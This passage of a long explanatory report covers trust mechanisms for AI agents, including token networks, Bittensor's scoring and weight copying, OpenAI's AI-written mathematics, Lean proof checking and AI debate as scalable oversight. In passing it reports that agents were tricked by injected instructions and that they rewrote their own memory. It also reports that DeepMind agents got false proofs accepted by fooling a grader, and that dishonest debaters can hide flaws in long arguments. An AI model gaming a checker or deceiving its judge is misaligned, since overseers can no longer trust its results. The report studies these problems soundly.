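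The experiments are better evidence that agents have these problems than that the harness would solve them, because Chugh and colleagues have not tested all five layers together. The jump from 0 to 90 per cent in the mixed group came from a change in memory, without any new norms, so ordinary improvements to agents may fix more than the researchers suggest. They reply that attackers will improve too.

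The harness has drawbacks. Taking turns slows a group down, and the firewall delays every message. A trick that works on an agent may also work on the model in the firewall that protects it. Rules for negotiating a business deal are harder to write than rules for booking a meeting, and the proposal leaves open who should write them and decide on penalties. The signed records would also contain private conversations, so data could leak from the institutions that investigate misconduct.

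### Ledgers and standards

A ledger-based scheme provides some of the same functions through a blockchain, a record that many computers keep and that no single one can change without the others noticing. Zhu and colleagues propose recording identities, permissions and task agreements on it, so that organisations without a common administrator can check them. Some schemes also require members to deposit tokens, which they lose if they misbehave.

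*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each agent's identity on the ledger to its code and to the person responsible for it. Editors could then have seen that TomWikiAssist's operator had changed its program. Agents would also have separate reputations for different subjects, so a good record in translation wouldn't help an agent be trusted with money. The evidence for this part of the design consists of simulated attacks on the reputation system and a prototype used to measure the overhead of identity checks.

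Like any provenance record, a ledger can't show whether its contents are correct. A record of an agent's code may also miss changes in its behaviour, since the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own instructions and memory. Permanent records also create a privacy risk, because an entry showing that Ana's agent contacted a cancer clinic would reveal something about her even if the test result stayed off the ledger. She and her clinic don't need a ledger, because the clinic controls the records and can issue the credential itself. Ledgers are more useful to agents whose principals have no institution they all trust.

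Standards are a more modest approach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its priorities are agent identity, authorisation and security, according to Shapira and colleagues. On 17 August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. With a common standard, Ana's agent could use the same kind of credential at any clinic, without the clinics having to join a ledger or adopt a complete social harness.

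Standards are slow to write, and agent software changes quickly. Ghumare says that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, is now wrong in its details. Standards also don't protect people who ignore the optional parts, such as signatures on Agent Cards. Shapira and colleagues question whether current agents can support standards for identity and authorisation at all, because the agents are so poor at separating instructions from data. The clinic's software avoids part of this problem by checking Ana's credential without a language model. Most of what a personal agent says in conversation has no such check. At a dinner like Chang's, for example, the agent has to judge what its owner would want it to share.

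## Networks that pay contributors in tokens

A clinic's agent can send a patient's agent a test result for free because the patient already pays the clinic, but an agent that wants a translation from a stranger's agent may have to buy it. Several networks use tokens for such payments. Tokens are digital coins that a blockchain records and people can trade on exchanges. Anyone can join these networks and try to earn tokens, so each network needs a way to decide which contributions to pay for.

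### SingularityNET's market for AI services

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", launched SingularityNET in 2017. He planned an open market where AI services would sell to people and to one another. Suppose a service charges 10 tokens to summarise a Portuguese news video. It could buy a transcript from another service for 3 tokens and a translation for 2, write the summary itself and keep the remaining 5. Goertzel expected most services to be narrow AI, but he hoped that as they learned which other services to hire, the network would develop a general intelligence that none of its members had.

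*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes an existing market in which developers list services and set a price per call. The buyer pays in tokens, which a smart contract (a program on the blockchain) holds until the service delivers. If the service produces a summary, for example, the contract can check that the summary arrived but not that it is accurate.

The hope for general intelligence has much weaker support. Human economies achieve things that no individual could, and prices might steer AI services towards useful combinations in the same way. But a service that buys a translation has to detect that it needs one and identify a bad one, which already takes fairly general ability. General-purpose agents can also now transcribe, translate and summarise by themselves, so they have less need to pay for a chain of narrow services.

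Goertzel is relying on a programming language, MeTTa, as well as the market. Forkast quotes him describing MeTTa as both his team's AGI "language of thought" and the language for smart contracts on a new blockchain.

### The alliance with Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol

SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in March 2024, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Fetch.ai runs a registry where agents can find one another, and Ocean runs a market for data. The three planned to merge their tokens into one. A fourth company, CUDOS, joined later that year.

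Ocean left the alliance on 9 October 2025 and, according to Forkast, blamed pressure from Fetch.ai. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of secretly creating tokens before the merger, exchanging them for 286 million of Fetch.ai's and moving many of those to exchanges and trading firms. Cryptonews' *Ocean vs. Fetch.ai Turns Ugly* reports that Ocean denied misusing tokens and said its treasury was intact. The analytics company Bubblemaps traced nearly 270 million tokens to the exchange Binance or a private trading firm, according to Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping 120 million in Fetch.ai tokens*. The tracing supports the claim that the tokens moved, but it can't show whether Ocean was entitled to move them. Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing* lists the other three companies as active members and a related lawsuit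 in New York as pending.

Independent evidence suggests that such networks are little used outside the cryptocurrency world. Allen and colleagues, most of them university researchers who study cryptocurrency, conclude that mainstream AI has not yet adopted decentralised governance and infrastructure to any real extent. They also find it unclear what decentralisation changes about markets for data and models, apart from how buyers pay. They are judging the whole field, not counting sales on SingularityNET or Ocean. Token prices can't replace such a count, because many people buy tokens only hoping to sell them for more. The alliance's own blockchain was still a test version for developers when Forkast described it.

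### How Bittensor scores contributors

Bittensor tries to pay for quality as well as delivery. It consists of subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or collecting data. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Contributors, called miners, produce the outputs, and validators score them. The network creates new tokens, called TAO, and gives 41 per cent of each subnet's share to contributors, 41 per cent to validators and 18 per cent to the subnet's owner, who writes its rules. Contributors can therefore earn tokens even if no customer buys anything. Existing holders bear the cost, because their tokens become a smaller share of the total.

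A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens it and its supporters have locked up in the network. This prevents a simple Sybil attack, since someone who divides a 40 per cent stake among twenty accounts still has 40 per cent of the influence.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the current scoring rule. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the contributors. For each contributor $j$, the network then finds the highest score that enough stake supports:

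$$c_j = \max\Big\{\, w : \sum_{i:\; s_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge \kappa \,\Big\}$$

Here $S_i$ is validator $i$'s share of the stake and $s_{ij}$ is the score it gives contributor $j$. The threshold $\kappa$ is 0.5 by default, according to Bittensor's *kappa*. The network lowers any score above $c_j$ to $c_j$.

Suppose three validators score two contributors, X and Y:

| Validator | Stake | Score for X | Score for Y | X after the cut | Y after the cut |
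|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 35% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 25% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Every validator gives X a score of at least 0.2. Validators B and C, who together hold 60 per cent of the stake, give it at least 0.3, but only C, with 25 per cent, gives it 0.9. The highest score backed by at least half the stake is therefore 0.3, so the network cuts C's score from 0.9 to 0.3.

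The network then multiplies each remaining score by the validator's stake and adds up the results. X gets 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26, and Y gets 0.55. X's share of the contributors' reward is 0.26/0.81, or 32 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without the cut. The rule worked well if C was trying to enrich a friend, but it made X's pay less accurate if C was the only validator to notice that X had improved.

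### What a majority of the stake can do

The protection disappears once a dishonest validator, or a group acting together, holds half the stake. Suppose a validator with 51 per cent gives a useless contributor a score of 1 and a good one 0, while everyone else does the opposite. The network keeps the useless contributor's score because a majority of the stake supports it, and cuts the honest validators' scores for the good contributor to 0 because only 49 per cent supports them. The useless contributor receives the whole contributors' reward. The dishonest validator eventually receives the whole validators' reward, because none of the honest validators' scores survive. If the dishonest validator had held 49 per cent of the stake instead, the useless contributor would have received nothing.

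An attacker may also be able to start with less than half of the stake and build a majority by staking the tokens it earns as rewards. Bittensor reports simulations in which an attacker with 40 per cent of the stake and at least 30 per cent of the useful work could do this over time. This happened when honest validators' scores varied a lot, which made dishonest scores harder to distinguish. To keep honest validators at 60 per cent of the stake, honest participants had to supply 60 per cent of the useful work if scores didn't vary, and 73 per cent at the highest variation tested.

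### Why validators copy scores

Under Bittensor's default settings, once scores have been steady for a while, a validator's reward is proportional to its stake multiplied by the total score it has left after the cut. Some subnets use a newer calculation. In the example above, each validator starts with a total score of 1. After the cut, A has 0.9 left, B has 1 and C has 0.4. C therefore receives 12 per cent of the validators' reward, although it has 25 per cent of the stake.

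If C submits 0.3 for X and 0.7 for Y instead of its own scores, it loses nothing to the cut and receives 26 per cent. It also avoids the work of evaluating anyone. A copier can calculate these numbers from scores that other validators have already published. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* warns that copiers have earned more than honest validators this way, because scores copied from the calculated consensus match it more closely than any one validator's own scores do. If most validators copy, a few honest ones evaluate contributors for the whole subnet.

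Bittensor's main defence against score copying is to have validators submit new scores encrypted, which the network reveals later. A copier then has only old scores to work from, and loses money if contributors' performance has changed since. Copying still pays when performance hasn't changed, because the old scores are still accurate.

Opentensor, the organisation behind Bittensor, tested this defence in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024). It added a simulated copier with 5 per cent of the stake to past data from 30 subnets. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay reduced the copier's return on its stake below that of the median validator. In the other 10, delays of up to about a day weren't enough. In all 30, copying remained more profitable than if the copier stopped validating and assigned its stake to an honest validator, which would normally keep 18 per cent of the reward. Longer delays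 would also make good new contributors wait longer for recognition.

Bittensor has changed its rules since then. In 2025 the staking company TrustedStake said the difference in returns between copiers and other validators had become negligible, according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. TrustedStake sells its service partly on this claim. Even if the claim is true, copying could still be more profitable, because honest validators must pay for their evaluations out of the same return.

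### Who holds the stake and who gets paid

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake and received 24 per cent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

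These figures exaggerate the inequality among validators because they include contributors, who don't need stake to receive a score. Among validators alone, the richest 1 per cent held 66 per cent of the stake in the median subnet. The figures also count wallets rather than people. One person may own several wallets, and a validator's wallet may include stake from many supporters. The supporters own those tokens, but the validator decides how to score with them, so power over scoring is still concentrated.

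Lui and Sun also measured how strongly rewards correlated with stake and performance. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Contributors | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that Bittensor pays mostly for stake and only weakly for quality. For validators, the rule itself ties rewards to stake. The link is harder to interpret for contributors, because the current rule doesn't use their own stake. Contributors who earn a lot may leave their tokens in the network, so high rewards could lead to large stakes rather than the reverse.

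The performance measure is also a poor guide to quality. For contributors, Bittensor defines it as the share of their scores that survives the cut. If every validator gives a contributor the same low score, the cut removes nothing, so the contributor's performance looks perfect even though its pay is low. A weak correlation is therefore unsurprising, and it can't show whether better work earns more. To test that, researchers would have to judge the outputs independently of the validators. The data also end the day before Bittensor introduced a major redesign. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company that combines AI with blockchains.

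Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet. This would make a majority harder to assemble if each wallet had a different owner. But a large holder could split its stake among several wallets, so the cap would bring back the Sybil attack that stake weighting prevents.

### Paying for information nobody can check

Buyers of data have a similar problem to Bittensor's validators. If half the datasets on a market are worth €100 to a buyer and half are junk worth €20, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most €60. If owners of good datasets won't sell for less than €80, they leave and only junk remains. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car. A seller can offer a sample, but unlike a test drive, a sample of data may already give the buyer much of what they wanted.

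Ocean Protocol lets buyers run a program on the data owner's servers without receiving a copy of the data, so they can't resell it. Allen and colleagues suggest that protected hardware could also test whether a dataset improves a model before anyone else sees the data. This test works if the buyer can measure the improvement, but it doesn't help much with opinions, such as a validator's view of which summary is better.

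Opentensor proposes peer prediction for opinions that nobody can check later. This method, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays a reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's.

Suppose 90 per cent of the answers on a network are good, and two reviewers, Maya and Tom, each judge an answer correctly 80 per cent of the time. Paying them whenever they agree would encourage them to lie. Good answers are so common that even when Maya thinks an answer is bad, there is a 62 per cent chance that Tom thinks it is good, so she is more likely to be paid if she says "good".

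Peer prediction turns Maya's report into a forecast instead. If she reports "good", the network forecasts a 78 per cent chance that Tom will report "good". If she reports "bad", it forecasts 62 per cent. It then pays her for the forecast's accuracy:

$$\text{payment} = 1 - (r - q)^2$$

Here $q$ is the forecast, and $r$ is 1 if Tom reports "good" and 0 if he reports "bad". In euros, her payments are:

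| | Tom reports "good" | Tom reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Maya reports "good" | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Maya reports "bad" | 0.85 | 0.62 |

If Tom is honest and Maya thinks the answer is bad, she earns 0.76 on average by saying so and 0.73 by lying. If she thinks it is good, she earns 0.83 on average by saying so and 0.80 by lying. The same is true for Tom, so it is an equilibrium for both to be honest, meaning neither gains by changing only their own behaviour.

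But there are other equilibria. If both reviewers always report "good" without reading the answers, each earns 0.95, compared with an average of 0.81 for honest work. Maya would then lose money by reporting "bad", even when an answer is bad. Always reporting "bad" is also an equilibrium, though it pays only 0.62. In both cases the reports contain no information. The network also has to know how common good answers are and how accurate reviewers are before it can calculate the forecasts.

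Bittensor's own rule has equilibria like this. If all the validators submit the same arbitrary scores, the network cuts nothing and pays them in proportion to their stake. They divide a fixed reward, so this doesn't earn them more in total, but it saves them the work of evaluating. Anyone who starts evaluating honestly has part of their score cut.

A later version of peer prediction removes the reward for giving every answer the same rating. It rewards reviewers based on how often they agree about the same answer, minus how often their reports on different answers match. In the example, honest reviewers agree about the same answer 68 per cent of the time and their reports on different answers match 62 per cent of the time, so they earn about 0.06 on average. Two reviewers who always say "good" match 100 per cent of the time in both cases, so they earn 0.

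Reviewers can still coordinate on an obvious feature such as length. If half the answers are long, and both reviewers rate long answers good and short ones bad, their ratings always match on the same answer but match only half the time on different answers. They earn 0.5, nearly eight times as much as honest reviewers. They can do this without conspiring, since copies of one language model may share a preference for long answers.

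The network can add occasional tests with known answers and fine reviewers who fail. If it tests one answer in 50, and cheaters always fail, the fine has to be at least 50 times what a cheater gains per answer to make cheating unprofitable. Opentensor mentions this approach but leaves it for future work. Somebody has to write the tests, know the right answers and keep the tests secret, so the other participants have to trust that person.

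### Open entry and no central owner

The strongest argument for token networks is that nobody needs permission to contribute. A student with a good model can compete with a large company, and an AI agent can receive tokens without a bank account. *Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) argues that open rules and shared incentives could help people and agents cooperate. Its third author is an AI trading agent. *Intelligent System of Emergent Knowledge* (Wei and Li, 2025) goes further and proposes a network where billions of people and AI agents have equal rights to take part. The paper is a company-style plan for the network's own token and offers no evidence that such a network works.

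Supporters also want the benefits of a large market without a company controlling it. Buyers go where there are many sellers, and sellers follow the buyers, so one market often comes to dominate. Its owner can then raise fees or favour its own products. If public software sets the rules instead, participants can inspect them, and no owner can quietly change them. However, Allen and colleagues cite a study of a vehicle rental market where central price-setting raised owners' revenue and lowered renters' prices, although owners earned less per rented hour. A central operator can see information about quality that individual sellers and buyers can't.

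These networks also retain central control. Bittensor's subnet owners write the scoring rules, and only the network's central governance can change $\kappa$. Ocean and Fetch.ai took their dispute to arbitration and a court.

Speculation makes token pay unpredictable. Unchained valued Ocean's 286 million Fetch.ai tokens at $191 million and Cryptonews valued them at $84 million, probably because they used prices from different dates. At the lower price, a contributor who earned the same number of tokens for the same work could have received less than half as much money. Supporters say stake gives validators a reason to protect quality, since their tokens lose value if the network becomes useless, but a validator with 1 per cent of the tokens bears only 1 per cent of that loss and keeps everything it saves by copying. Larger holders lose more if the network fails, but they also have more power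 to direct rewards to themselves.

Better accounting of contributions can't solve the problem of judging their quality. *DAO-Agent* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying agents by Shapley value, with a cryptographic proof that the network did the calculation correctly. The system was tested on cryptocurrency trading, where profit measures success. An essay or a piece of advice has no such measure, so somebody would have to score it, and the proof would show only that the network had processed those scores correctly.

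Paying in tokens works best for tasks whose results can be tested easily and objectively. A computer can prove that it is still storing a file, so a storage network doesn't need validators to vote on the quality of its work. A weather-forecasting subnet can compare its forecasts with the actual weather a day later. A subnet that pays for essays has to rely on opinions or an automatic score, and contributors who learn what raises the score can earn more without writing better essays.

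## Mathematical results from AI that people must check

Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are even easier to test than weather forecasts, because a computer can check them at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not made public. Some of the results came with formal proofs, but people have to check the others by reading them.

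### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts cover 372 families of results, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI has not published the prompts.

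Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, the proof assistant also used to check attempts at the Erdős problems. The share of papers checked in Lean may be different. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean proof.

OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company admits some results without Lean proofs could have problems. OpenAI promises quick corrections and keeps earlier versions public.

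The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, assumptions and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, counting only the problems found so far.

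The release's major claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. IBTimes Australia reported in October that mathematicians had confirmed neither, and that a major result usually needs months or years of review. Engadget wrote that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia says the group has not endorsed them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group called the release the start of a process.

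Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about results without Lean proofs.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The same model had already produced a more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that such a breakdown is possible.

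The prize rules accept an example in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, and OpenAI's example uses such a force. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

OpenAI divided its agents into groups and gave them different versions of the question, so some tried to prove that flows stay smooth while others looked for one that breaks down. It later used its coding software, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and found a proof about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version of the proof.

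Mathematicians believe the theorem, but they have learned little from the 166-page paper. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). In October a group led by Anders Hansen, at Cambridge and elsewhere, showed that the Lean proof and the written paper differ. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem is therefore very likely true, but experts still need to review the written proof.

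### How a proof assistant checks a proof

To see how Lean works, take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In formal terms, if $a = 2m$ and $b = 2n$, there is a whole number $k$ for which $a + b = 2k$. The author of the proof has to supply $k$, which is $m + n$, and name the rule that makes it work:

$$2m + 2n = 2(m + n)$$

A small program called the kernel confirms that this rule, applied to $m$ and $n$, gives exactly the required equation. If the author supplies $m + n + 1$ instead, the two sides don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. A long proof has many steps like this one, and the kernel checks them all.

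The kernel checks only the steps of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether the author is a professor, a fraud or an AI system that tried many wrong answers first. People who rely on the proof need to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect. They can also run the proof through independently written checkers in case the kernel has a bug.

Readers still have to check for two loopholes. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and continue, so a complete proof must contain none. In August OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that none of the proofs contained "sorry". An author can also add an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who adds the axiom 0 = 1 can prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so readers can easily detect this trick.

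The software around a checker needs the same care. Google DeepMind's agents, for example, got false proofs accepted by tricking an automatic grader.

### What Lean can't check

Lean may accept a proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Most readers would call the statement "$n - (n + 1) = 0$ for every natural number $n$" false, but Lean will accept a proof of it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people still have to check for such mismatches. Checking the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, because the statement may take up a page and the proof hundreds, but people also have to check the definitions that the statement uses.

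A written proof may be wrong even if the statement it is meant to prove is true. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to put a false proof of a true claim into Lean. The claim was that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 at $x = 0$, where the original expression gives 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted the result, which could mislead people into thinking that the written proof was correct.

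Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One step in the paper controls the size of a solution using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is a weaker result. They don't claim that the paper's version is false, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who uses the paper's version in new work relies on a step that Lean hasn't checked.

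They also argue that no program can translate all mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim is about mathematical writing in general, so people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, though doing so for hundreds of papers would be a lot of work.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new, who deserves credit or why it matters. Scientific American reports that a key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's first announcement did not credit. A more serious dispute arose over Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour about their work. According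 to Infobae, Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied seeing their work, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. A Lean proof doesn't record where its ideas came from, so it can't settle the dispute.

### Freivalds' test

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example with matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose an untrusted computer returns a matrix $C$ as the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, $A$ and $B$. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of its million entries, or a billion in all.

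Freivalds' test avoids multiplying $A$ by $B$. The checker picks a column $r$ of 1,000 random digits, each 0 or 1, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

The checker multiplies a matrix by a column three times, to compute $Br$, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$. Each product takes a million multiplications, so the whole check takes about three million.

Here is a small example with one wrong entry:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}$$

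The 13 should be 12. There are four possible columns of random digits:

| Random digits $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 | No |
| 0, 1 | 6, 12 | 6, 13 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 10, 22 | 10, 23 | Yes |

The test finds the error half the time, and it does at least this well for matrices of any size. Each wrong entry in $C$ is multiplied by a random digit. If all the other digits stay fixed, changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in the wrong entry's row, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values.

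One check therefore misses an error at most half the time, and the chance that 20 independent checks all miss it is at most 1 in $2^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty checks take about 60 million multiplications, which is 6 per cent of the number the schoolbook method takes.

The check works no matter how the other computer found $C$. But the checker must keep its random digits secret until it has received $C$, because anyone who knew them could choose errors that cancel out in the check.

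### Interactive proofs

Most claims have no such equation to test, but a checker can sometimes ask questions instead. Suppose Lena is colour-blind and two balls look identical to her, but Omar says they are different colours. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Omar has to say whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So if he is right 20 times in a row, Lena can be almost certain that the colours differ.

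Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a checker with limited time can use this method to verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. One such problem is whether the first player can always win a complicated board game of limited length.

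An interactive proof works only if the problem is exact enough for a computer to solve in principle. It can't show that a city should build a tram line, because people first have to agree on what counts as a good outcome.

### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a looser version for such questions, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person who knows less than either picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

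Suppose one system says that 1,024 payments add up to €50,000 and the other says €49,000. The judge asks both for the total of each half. Since the systems disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half, and the judge divides that half again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single payment. The judge checks only that payment's receipt, and the system that lied loses.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models that had read a story argued over a question about it in front of a judge who couldn't read the story. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with the debate and 60 per cent without it. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real,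 which gave the judge a small objective check.

Other results are less encouraging. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably beat the judge answering alone. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for each side and found no benefit.

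Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also found, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI advisers debate than after hearing one adviser alone. The researchers could measure accuracy because the claims had known answers, which a judge in real use wouldn't have.

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can also win by making an argument too long to search. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong, and a random guess would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The payments example worked because the honest system knew every total. Two debaters that are copies of one model might also overlook the same mistake.

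In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in which the second system gives each step a probability of being right, instead of having to point to the flaw. They prove that honest arguments can then win, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is unclear how many real arguments meet this condition.

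### The work left for reviewers

OpenAI's manuscripts take longer to check than to produce, whereas checking is usually quicker. The model produced the average result with about three hours' worth of computing. If a specialist needs 40 hours to check each paper, which is probably optimistic for a difficult one, the remaining 719 would take 28,760 hours, or a year's work for about 16 people. X has a similar shortage of reviewers when AI systems write notes faster than volunteers can rate them, but almost anyone can rate a note, and some of these papers may have only a few dozen qualified readers.

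Poor writing makes the papers harder to check. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Bauerschmidt's remark suggests that these papers get attention partly because OpenAI published them, so an unknown student with an equally good AI-written proof might not find a reader.

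In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer-science surveys and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, after AI tools made such papers easy to produce. OpenAI put its manuscripts on GitHub instead of arXiv, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is still looking at alternatives hosted by the mathematics community.

With other results, OpenAI has left less work for strangers. According to OpenAI, when one of its models disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the ten results it released in August, all of which had Lean proofs.

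The best rule for a mass release would be to publish a Lean proof with every main result, since most of the work would then fall to the company that chose to produce so many. This would have been unreasonable until recently because, as Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, writing formal proofs was very tedious. Astra's 17 hours on Navier–Stokes suggest that a large AI company can now produce such proofs for many results.

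One objection is that some results would be much harder to formalise. The research institute Epoch AI calls formalisation an entirely separate project that may take enormous effort, especially where Lean's libraries lack the necessary definitions. Waiting would also delay true results that others could use. OpenAI's advisory group had urged AI companies to publish promptly and disclose their models, prompts and computing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A reasonable compromise would be to publish unformalised results on a separate list, so that readers don't mistake them for checked ones.

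Keeping a proof secret until experts approve it has a different drawback, which is that nobody else can look for mistakes. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another million-dollar problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of a theory in particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. Other reviewers don't have to check the proof for now, but the public has already heard the claim.

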